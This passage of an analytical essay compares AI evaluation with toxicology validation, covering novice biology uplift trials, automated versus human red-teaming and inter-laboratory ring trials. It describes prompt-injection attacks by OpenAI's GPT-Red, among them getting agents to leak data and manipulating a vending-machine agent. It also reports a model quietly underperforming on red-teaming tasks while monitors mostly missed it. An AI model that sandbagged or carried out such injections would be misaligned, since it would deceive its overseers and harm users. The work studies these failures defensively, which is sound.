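The simulation used one model and one set of instructions. Simulated users who forget symptoms, ask leading questions or distrust the answer might behave more like people. A developer who built them would need to validate them against real users, as Bean and colleagues did, before relying on the results. The human study is also a limited reference, because the participants weren't ill and the scenarios described common conditions.

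### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

Developers use biology benchmarks partly to judge whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By early 2025, the scores had become alarming. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But someone who gets good answers from a model may still fail in a laboratory.

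*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled part of the process of producing a virus. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

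Four people in the group with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with any effect from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

Nine completions are too few to show that the models made no difference. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The rate in the internet group was much lower, and they calculate that at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6%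 to 13.2%.

The trial does rule out a very large effect in that setting. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers stop treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Instead, they should use equivalence testing, which means choosing the smallest effect that would matter and checking whether the data exclude it. The paper gives a fivefold improvement as an example. The trial excludes that, but not a twofold improvement. Its designers had set out to detect an increase, so they chose no such threshold in advance, and whether the result is reassuring depends on where the threshold is set.

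The group with models did better on measures of partial progress. On one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The share of participants who reached a step was also higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, puts the count at 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to pool all the tasks. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.

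In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went through participants' transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks and found that choosing the wrong materials was a cause of the result. Some commentators had instead taken the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on manual skills that a chatbot can't teach. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 of the 77 began the hands-on part with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

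That is a success rate of 41%, so a lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it appeared. But the 29 may also have been better than the others at laboratory work. The models often gave wrong advice and did badly on poorly written questions. The benchmarks did not reveal this weakness because experts write the benchmark questions and use the correct technical terms.

### When the outcome is a set of questions

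Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used tasks that people can do on a computer. They gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, did coding tasks, usually one each.

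Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. The study reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a benchmark where the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so both groups already had the most useful source.

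Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models. As in the medical study, the models alone often did better than the people using them. On two of the benchmarks, the models alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices with models scored 25% and 42%.

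Both the laboratory trial and this study recruited novices, compared access to models with access to the internet alone, and used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Success in growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
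| Completion of all core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference is probably not due to chance, because a 3.4-fold increase in the completion rate, matching the increase in accuracy, would lie outside the laboratory trial's interval. The participants also differed, since some in the computer-based study had experience of evaluating or prompting language models. But the most obvious difference between the studies is the outcome they measured, and a validator's conclusion would depend on it. The benchmarks look like a reasonable guide to how much models help novices when compared with the computer-based results, but a poor one when compared with completed laboratory work.

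The computer-based study is a lenient test of the benchmarks because it measures human outcomes with benchmark problems. A participant who copies a model's answers gets the same score as the model, so agreement between the two scores is little evidence of anything but copying. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, to show whether the person contributed anything. Zhang and colleagues had all three results for most of their benchmarks.

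Their outcome suits a developer who wants to know whether novices can obtain expert information. If the developer wants to know whether novices could act on that information, laboratory results are closer to the target outcome, though still some way from it. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete process. No trial can measure the harm itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating a safe task by checking how well it predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They give explaining 25% of the variation in the results as an example of a minimum. That is a low bar, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5, and a task that met it might not predict performance on a dangerous task as well.

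### What forecasters had expected

Before the laboratory trial's results came out, 77 people predicted them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for completing the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
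|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial shows that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help. Their median forecast was 27%, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. Their median forecast of 12% for the internet group is consistent with the trial's results. The trial is too small to show that they overestimated the relative benefit of a model, because 27% is 2.25 times 12% and the trial's interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

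The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The forecasts still show the risk of using expert opinion as the reference when nobody can measure the outcome, because a panel of virologists would have approved a benchmark that predicted a success rate of 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%. The trial affected their estimates of the risk, but the estimates changed proportionally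 much less than the success rate.

### Using outcome studies when the models keep changing

Newer models have since surpassed all those in these four studies, so the percentages don't describe the systems that people use at the end of 2026. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and the newest models in the other three studies date from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the laboratory trial, and think a new trial could find a larger benefit. But the forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

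Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. If almost every model solves a task, scores on that task can't predict which models help people more.

The methods remain useful whatever model a developer tests. Researchers can still resubmit merged code, hide the source of each result from the assessors and include a control group without AI. The same kinds of gap between scores and outcomes are also worth checking for, though some are more likely to close than others. A better chatbot might ask when the headache began, so fewer users would leave out the symptom that matters. A model that writes tidier code would narrow the gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments without any change in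 the tests. Other gaps depend on the test itself, since a set of written questions won't measure whether a person can carry out the answers by hand, however good the model becomes.

Four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. In a personal post for METR, one of the people who ran the trial therefore proposed a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model still predict what people can do. This would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after release. That rules out models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

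The trial cost $1.9 million, four to six times the average that Harrill gives for a toxicological validation study. That is still comparable to the cost of building a biology benchmark. The post puts one at about $0.4 million and another at $2.9 million. Staff were harder to find than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. The post also warns that trials may underestimate what a model makes possible, because participants may not have learned to use it well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to check.

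For the time between trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that uses a model's benchmark scores to predict the improvement in human performance, and running a new trial when the prediction crosses a set limit. But with two trials a year and one result from each, an equation that used five benchmarks would need three years of trials just to have more results than coefficients. Testing several models in each trial would produce results faster, but each group would be smaller, and the laboratory trial was already too small with two groups.

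It is also hard to keep the test conditions fixed in these trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies. The interviewees described models changing during a study, participants' skill with AI changing, and control groups that are hard to keep away from AI. Hong and colleagues gave their participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out late in the eight weeks, so the trial measured a changing mixture of models. This made it more realistic but harder to repeat. One remedy suggested in the interviews is to use saved versions of the models, which matches the toxicologists' rule of freezing the method.

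METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) didn't need a control group without AI because it compared people using two different models. METR randomly assigned them to Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one programming task and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But a benchmark that developers use to rank models should at least rank these two correctly, and researchers could check this for many pairs of models without asking anyone to work without AI.

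## Comparing automated red-teaming with human red-teaming

In the EU's skin irritation study, the validators gave each test 58 chemicals whose rabbit results were already on file. A red team has to find its own items. Nobody can label every question that a user might ask, so there is no list of known failures for calculating a red team's sensitivity and no set of harmless cases for its specificity. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse sets of red-teaming prompts. Twenty of them described the work as exploring a space of possible prompts. The other two described it as classification, with labels for harmful content fixed in advance. The EU procedure suits that narrower task, which is essentially the grader's job. (Most of the 22 were doctoral students, so people inside companies may see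 it differently.)

An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence of safety. If one prompt in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer, a team that tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a million attempts by the public would almost certainly find at least one. Skilled red-teamers have better odds because they don't choose prompts at random, but nobody knows how much better. A red team can therefore report only that it found nothing in the time it had, whereas a cell test can clear a particular chemical with a known error rate.

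### GPT-Red and its human competitors

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to red-team other models. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which content planted in an email, web page or file makes an AI agent act against its user's wishes, for example by sending private data to a stranger.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. In their technical paper on GPT-Red, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that in early training runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders made its attacks more diverse. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already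 noted that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, came from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers gave the models random code names, much as validators send out chemicals under code numbers.

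The 13% is hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement presents it as the share of scenarios in which people succeeded, while Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. It matches neither of the corresponding figures that Dziemian and colleagues published. For every model they tested, at least 35% of the scenarios had at least one successful participant, and at most 8.5% of individual attempts succeeded.

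OpenAI may have obtained the 13% by rerunning attacks from the competition on GPT-5.1. If so, people had written most of their attacks for other models, while GPT-Red could tailor its attacks to GPT-5.1. If people as a group succeeded in 40% of the scenarios, GPT-Red would still be well ahead, but by a factor of two instead of six.

GPT-Red led partly because it could practise on the target model, trying attacks and revising them before submitting one. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers without such practice, and significantly better with it. The human red-teamers could also make repeated attempts, but they had to write and revise each attack themselves.

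GPT-Red has also worked outside the competition, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI set GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then achieved all three on the real machine.

These results are good evidence that GPT-Red can outperform typical human red-teamers at finding prompt injections when someone has already chosen the scenario and the goal, but they don't show that it finds everything people find. Wallace and colleagues say people may discover new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. They also report that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and attempts to get forbidden advice. A developer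 therefore couldn't use the 84% figure to justify dismissing the experts who look for dangerous biology advice.

OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red "alongside human and third-party red-teaming". Public competitions have also continued. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers repeated their competitions several times up to August 2026, and several leading developers are sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use.

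### Failures that are not on the list

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that comparisons like this one combine two abilities, searching a given list of harms thoroughly and noticing that the list is incomplete. Automation is better at the first. Gaikwad thinks the second usually takes someone who knows a setting in which the missing harm occurs, and proposes scoring the two separately. The second score would measure how fast red-teamers find kinds of harm that nobody had listed.

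Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from an English benchmark and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog to show that such gaps exist. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave no unsafe responses in English but gave 35 (9.3%) in the 375 translated cases. An automated grader labelled the responses, and nobody who spoke the languages checked its labels. If the grader wrongly flagged 9% of safe responses in these languages, those errors alone would account for almost the whole result. The 375 cases also provide less evidence than 375 different requests would, because they are the same 75 requests repeated in five languages.

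Even if all 35 responses were unsafe, the experiment would support only part of the argument, that an English list misses failures. But once a person had thought of adding languages, a program found those failures on a laptop in about two hours. The experiment didn't test the stronger reason for keeping people from the countries concerned, which is that they may find harms that translation can't reveal.

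Human red-teamers don't always look beyond the list either. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. One worked for a social media company where each team member monitored an assigned set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. Another tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. A program could probably take over much of that work with little loss, because the employers had already restricted the search. To find out what experts can add, a validator has to let them search freely.

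### Making the comparison fair

Human red-teamers vary widely in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of these families were each written entirely by a single participant.

The result therefore depends on whether the validator scores individuals or the group. If each of 100 people has a 3% chance of succeeding in a given scenario, the average person succeeds in 3% of scenarios, but at least one person succeeds in 95% of them. Developers normally hire specialists, so a validator should compare the program with a team like the one it would replace.

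The number of attempts matters just as much. Participants in the competition could switch between models and scenarios at any time, so they attacked some far more often than others. GPT-5.1 was included only in the final wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. On every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so participants might have found considerably more if the competition had lasted longer.

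Giving a program and human testers the same number of hours favours the program, which can make thousands of attempts while a person writes a few. Matching the number of attempts instead favours people, who can think for longer about each one. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, matched the number of queries and still found that their program discovered failures 3.9 times as fast as manual testing, though they tested only one open model.

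No single budget is fair to both automated and human red-teaming in every respect. A practical solution is to give each method the budget the developer would spend on it in practice, require equal effort on every scenario, and record when each new failure was found. If the human experts were still finding new failures at a steady rate when their time ran out, the result mostly reflects how many hours the developer paid for.

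### Comparing the failures that each side finds

A developer who wants to replace experts with a program needs to know what share of the failures that experts find the program also finds. The share of the program's failures that experts also find shows how much the developer would miss by relying on experts alone. The developer can calculate both shares without a complete list of failures.

For example, if experts find 40 distinct failures in a model and an automated red-teamer finds 90, with 30 in common, the automated red-teamer has found 75% of the failures that the experts found, and the experts have found 33% of those that the automated red-teamer found. Together they have found 100 distinct failures, of which 30 were found by both, 10 only by the experts and 60 only by the automated red-teamer.

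The overlap can also be used to estimate how many failures both sides missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the experts' 40 failures are the marked fish. The program found 75% of them. If it also found 75% of all the failures in the model, its 90 failures are 75% of the total, so

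total = (40 × 90) / 30 = 120.

The two sides found 100 failures between them, so about 20 remain that neither found. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 45.

The formula assumes that one side's chance of finding a failure doesn't depend on whether the other side found it. That assumption is usually wrong, because some failures are easier than others for both sides to find. In the next table, the model actually has 200 failures, but the two sides still find 40 and 90 of them, with 30 in common.

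| | Easy failures | Hard failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Found by experts | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by the program | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Found by both | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The validator would see only the 40, 90 and 30 in the last column and estimate that 20 failures remained, when 100 did. Applying the formula separately to the easy and hard failures gives the right totals of 50 and 150. In practice, the validator may not know which failures were hard to find, and an overlap of three is too small for a reliable estimate.

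Shared blind spots cause the same error in a more extreme form. If neither side tests the model in Swahili, failures that occur only in Swahili can't appear in either count, and no formula can estimate them from those counts. The estimate covers only the failures that both sides had some chance of finding, so it is better to treat it as a minimum.

The estimate can also be far too high if the experts see the program's results first and deliberately look elsewhere, because a smaller overlap makes the formula give a larger number of undiscovered failures. The two sides therefore have to work separately until both have handed in their results.

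The validator also has to decide what counts as one failure. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. That could count as one failure, or 21, or more, and the choice changes the overlap. A sensible rule is to treat two attacks as the same failure if a single repair would stop both, though the developer may not know until it tries the repair.

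People who don't know whether a failure was found by automated or human red-teaming should then confirm that it is real. They need to repeat each attack several times because the model's behaviour varies from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least 50% worked again, but many failed. Checking each attack only once would wrongly rule out some real weaknesses.

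Finally, a simple count gives every failure the same weight. Suppose all 30 shared failures are minor, such as a rude reply, but two of the ten that only the experts found would let a stranger empty a user's bank account. The program still found 75% of the failures the experts found, but neither of the two serious ones. If a serious failure counts as 100 minor ones, the experts' findings have a total weight of 238 (two serious and 38 minor), and the program found 30 of that, or 13%. The weights are arbitrary, so it is clearer to report the overlap separately for each level of severity.

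ECVAM accepted EPISKIN, which also detected about 75%, but its first-round errors were mostly on borderline chemicals. Accepting an automated red-teamer with the same detection rate would be justified only if the failures it missed were similarly minor or doubtful.

### What practitioners think of the tools

The people Ren and colleagues interviewed included 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom hoped for automated help but didn't rely on the available tools. They called the tools inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One argued that recognising harmful content often takes human thinking.

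A few red-teamers used AI for particular jobs. One, who was short of good examples of misinformation, collected real ones and had ChatGPT write many versions of each. The whole team adopted the method. Another thought experts in different fields should supply the first examples and principles for building an automated tool.

The interviews are limited evidence about the tools of late 2026. They came out before GPT-Red, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Participants can report whether a tool was useful to them, but not how many failures it would have found if they had used it more.

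More recent evidence comes from a small trial at Faculty, a company that tests AI models for developers. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes Faculty's tool, ARES, which is separate from Liang and colleagues' system of the same name. The tool generates questions on a topic that an expert chooses, holds conversations with the model, scores them for risk and uses the scores to choose further questions. The expert can sort the conversations by score and take over any of them.

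Seven biology experts tested two open models with the tool and with an ordinary chat window, in varying order. They generated hundreds of conversations with the tool and a median of five per session in the chat window, though some chat-window conversations were as long as 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with the tool, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' compliance with dangerous requests.

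Scores are higher partly because more conversations give a model more chances to fail. Finding more failures is a benefit of automation if the failures are genuine, but the experts had mixed trust in the automated scores. Manual testing also remained better for creative work and for questions that needed subtle knowledge of the field. Clarke works for the company that built the tool and acknowledges that the sample was small. Still, the experts' reservations resemble those in Ren and colleagues' interviews, even though this tool was built specifically for experts.

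### Replacing, reducing or refining the experts' work

The toxicologists' 3Rs have rough equivalents for expert red-teamers, but the reasons differ because experts, unlike lab animals, agree to the work and get paid.

| Aim in toxicology | Equivalent in red-teaming | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The program does all the searching | It finds nearly all the serious failures that experts find, including kinds nobody had listed |
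| Reduction | Experts work fewer hours | The hours removed would have found little that the program misses |
| Refinement | The program prepares material, and experts choose what to pursue | Experts find more serious failures with the material than without it in the same time |

The average cost of finding a failure is a poor guide to whether a developer should dismiss its experts. Suppose, with invented costs, that the experts in the earlier example cost €20,000 and the program €2,000. The average is then €500 per failure for the experts and about €22 for the program. But the experts add only the ten failures that the program missed, so each of those costs €2,000 to find. Dismissing the experts saves money only if leaving those ten failures in the model would cost less than €2,000 each on average, and one serious failure could easily cost more than €20,000.

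Replacing human red-teaming, like replacing animal tests, also removes the results that might expose a mistake in the new method. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a recent OpenAI model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming without making this apparent, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If an automated red-teamer held back in this way, it would report few failures, and the model under test would look safe. Human experts working separately could expose the problem by finding failures that the automated red-teamer should have found.

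Attackers' changing methods are a further reason to keep people involved in security testing. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a commentary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular defences. CAISI considers competitions a better way to measure how defences will hold up against these attackers. Validating a program against past experts would not show that it can match attackers who later develop new methods.

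**Reduction.** ECVAM trusted EpiDerm's positive results more than its negative ones, which suggests a way to cut the experts' hours. A developer could act on any failure that the program finds and people confirm, and send experts only to the areas where it found nothing. This works better than shortening every session. In the table of easy and hard failures, the program found 27 of the experts' 30 easy failures but only three of their ten hard ones, and experts probably find the easy ones first, so the last hours of a session may be the most useful.

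In refinement, a program prepares material, as Faculty's tool does, so that experts spend less time writing questions and more time interpreting the answers. They can also take a promising conversation in a direction the program would not have tried. Refinement needs the least evidence about what the program misses, because the experts can still search for themselves. However, they may spend all their time on the highest-scoring conversations, and if the scores don't reflect a certain kind of harm, the experts may miss it too. They should therefore also read some low-scoring conversations and spend part of their time working without the tool.

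Sessions in which experts work without the program also let the developer estimate how many failures remain, based on the overlap between what the experts and the program find. The estimate works only if the two sets of results are independent, and they no longer are once experts work from the program's output. A few days of separate work on each major model would provide the estimate and show whether the program still finds what the experts find.

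Refinement in the toxicologists' original sense, causing less suffering, is also relevant to red-teamers. Many of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed found examining violent or pornographic material distressing, and most of their employers offered no formal psychological support. A program could reduce how much of this material people see if it removes duplicates and handles routine cases, but could increase it if it searches for the worst material and puts it at the top of the list. A developer that introduces such a program should therefore also measure how much disturbing content each person views.

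## Checking that other laboratories get the same result

Most of the AI evaluations described so far were each run by a single team, usually once. EU validators put little trust in a result until other laboratories have repeated it, because a developer's staff may depend on habits or equipment that the written protocol leaves out.

### Repeatability within one laboratory

Toxicologists repeat a cell test on different days and with fresh batches of cells. An AI developer can similarly check an automated grader by having it score the same outputs again. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, had its grader score three models' answers five times each. Each model's overall score varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 86% to 90% of the individual answers got the same score all five times.

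The overall score is stable because small changes up and down cancel out across 9,045 answers. The grader is therefore repeatable enough to rank the three models, but it may not be for a pharmacy that holds back individual replies, since the same reply could pass one day and fail the next.

Repeatability also depends on what the grader is marking. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked 15 handwritten university exams more than once. It gave the same marks each time on three of the multiple-choice questions. On a drawing question, the agreement coefficient (1 is perfect) was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.80, and it was below 0.5 on two other questions. An average over the whole exam would have hidden these differences, so a developer should report repeatability separately for each type of item.

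### How a ring trial works

Milcamps, Liska and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of the AR-CALUX® In Vitro Method Used to Detect Chemicals*, describe a successful ring trial of a test for chemicals that mimic or block male sex hormones. The test uses human cells engineered to give off light when a hormone activates them. EURL ECVAM organised the trial in these steps:

1. It tried out the developer's draft protocol in its own laboratory and rewrote it until the instructions were unambiguous. It also set rules for rejecting a run, for example if a known hormone failed to produce the expected response.
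2. It grew and froze a large stock of the cells and sent samples to every laboratory.
3. It chose three laboratories, in Sweden, France and the UK, using criteria fixed in advance. The developer, a Dutch company, took part as a fourth.
4. The three new laboratories received training and then tested six chemicals without code numbers, to show that they could carry out the protocol.
5. All four laboratories tested 20 chemicals under code numbers and had to complete three valid runs for each.
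6. A statistician on the organisers' side reanalysed the data, and only then did the organisers reveal which chemical was which.

Each laboratory reproduced its own results for 94.7% to 100% of the chemicals, and the laboratories agreed with one another on all of them. With only 20 chemicals, the true rate of agreement between laboratories could plausibly be as low as about 83%.

Transfer to new laboratories often goes less smoothly. *Improving Quality in Nanoparticle-Induced Cytotoxicity Testing by a Tiered Inter-Laboratory Comparison Study* gave 15 laboratories the same protocol for measuring how badly nanoparticles damage cells. All 15 had already shown that they could grow the cells properly, but only eight completed three valid runs with the control chemical. Only five did so with one kind of plastic particle, and four with the other.

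Organisers have to decide in advance what counts as agreement. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* mentions targets of 85% within a laboratory and 80% between laboratories for tests that sort chemicals into two classes. The rate of agreement between laboratories depends on how many take part. If each laboratory independently gets the usual result for a chemical 93% of the time, two laboratories will agree on 87% of the chemicals, three will all agree on 80%, and four on 75%. The same test would just meet the target with three laboratories and miss it with four. According to Harrill, some recent studies have used only two or three.

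Including more chemicals near the cut-off also lowers agreement, even if the laboratories' measurements are almost the same. Some newer trials therefore compare the measurements themselves. In a trial of a test on fish gill cells, five laboratories measured the concentration at which each of six chemicals halved cell survival. AI developers could compare graders' raw scores as well as their verdicts. Two teams that give a reply scores of 2 and 3 nearly agree, but if the threshold is 3, one passes the reply and the other fails it.

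### The failure of the MCF-7 study

In June 2004, CertiChem, an American company, nominated a test based on MCF-7 cells for validation in the United States. These human breast cancer cells multiply in response to oestrogen, so the test could in principle detect chemicals that mimic the hormone and chemicals that block it.

NICEATM's *Draft Validation Study Report MCF-7 Cell Proliferation Test Method* (2012) gives the results of the ring trial. (NICEATM is the US government's centre for evaluating alternatives to animal tests.) The developer's laboratory, a Japanese company and the Korean drug regulator tested the same 26 substances. A US government supplier sent out the substances, labelled with different code numbers for each laboratory. Every package also contained a sealed envelope naming the substance in case of an accident, but nobody opened one.

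| | Developer (US) | Hiyoshi (Japan) | Drug regulator (Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result on repeat runs, oestrogen mimics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same result on repeat runs, oestrogen blockers | 67% | 33% | 92% |
| Correct classification, oestrogen mimics | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Correct classification, oestrogen blockers | 100% | 69% | 62% |

The Korean laboratory had the most repeatable results for blockers but the least accurate classifications. One possible reason is that a single run often decided the outcome. A follow-up test had to confirm any positive result, but laboratories usually ran it only once, while they ran the main test at least three times for 12 of the substances. In Korea, the follow-up contradicted the main test for 16 of 21 substances.

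All three laboratories agreed on 19 of the 26 substances (73%) when testing for mimics, and on 14 (54%) when testing for blockers. Their agreement on blockers was not much better than chance. The laboratories classified eight, five and six substances as blockers, and if they had picked that many at random, they would have agreed on about 44% of the list. Chance agreement for mimics would have been about 26%, so the test worked much better for mimics.

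The organisers ended the study because the laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. By then it had cost $4 million. Harrill attributes the failure to a relatively minor difference in procedure. A cheap trial run in a second laboratory before the full study might have exposed the difference.

Nobody could have seen the problem in the developer's own results. In *A robotic MCF-7:WS8 cell proliferation assay*, Casey, Yang and colleagues presented only those results and concluded that the test was at least as accurate as others that regulators had accepted. Five of the six authors had worked for the developer or owned shares in it. Their figures may well be right for the developer's laboratory, but regulators need a test that works in other laboratories too.

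Laboratories may get different results even when they share a protocol and a batch of cells. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* reports that two American universities bought MCF-7 cells from the same lot and followed the same strict procedures, but their cells responded differently to oestrogen. One university then examined both sets of cells and still found differences, which ruled out the staff as the cause. The cells differed genetically, although the standard identity check had shown them to be the same.

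### The dispute over making ring trials optional

Acceptance of a new test can take many years, and some people have suggested making ring trials optional to speed it up. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (2024) argues against this idea, saying that ring trials are indispensable and often do not cause the delay.

The ring trial of KeratinoSens, a skin allergy test that uses light-producing skin cells, took less than a year and finished in early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt the test until 2015. Experiments with the fish gill test took less than two years, and adoption took another five. The ring trial and adoption of kDPRA, another skin allergy test, took three years in total.

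The slow cases usually involved a test that was not ready. One allergy test, h-CLAT, initially missed its target for agreement between laboratories, and its developers had to revise the protocol and run further trials. In a study of DNA damage in animals, two laboratories got a negative result for a chemical the organisers had included as a known positive.

In other trials, laboratories got different results for reasons that nobody would have thought to cover in the protocol. A test on embryonic stem cells failed in some laboratories because the cells stuck to their plastic dishes. The dishes had the same order number everywhere, but the manufacturer had probably sterilised those for the American market differently. In a study of cell poisoning, one laboratory got odd results because its staff, who had experience of similar tests, had added a treatment to help the cells grow, which made them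 less sensitive.

The 2024 reply also makes a legal argument. OECD countries accept one another's safety data without repeating the tests, but may stop if they doubt that another country's laboratories would get the same results. Companies and regulators might then go back to animal tests.

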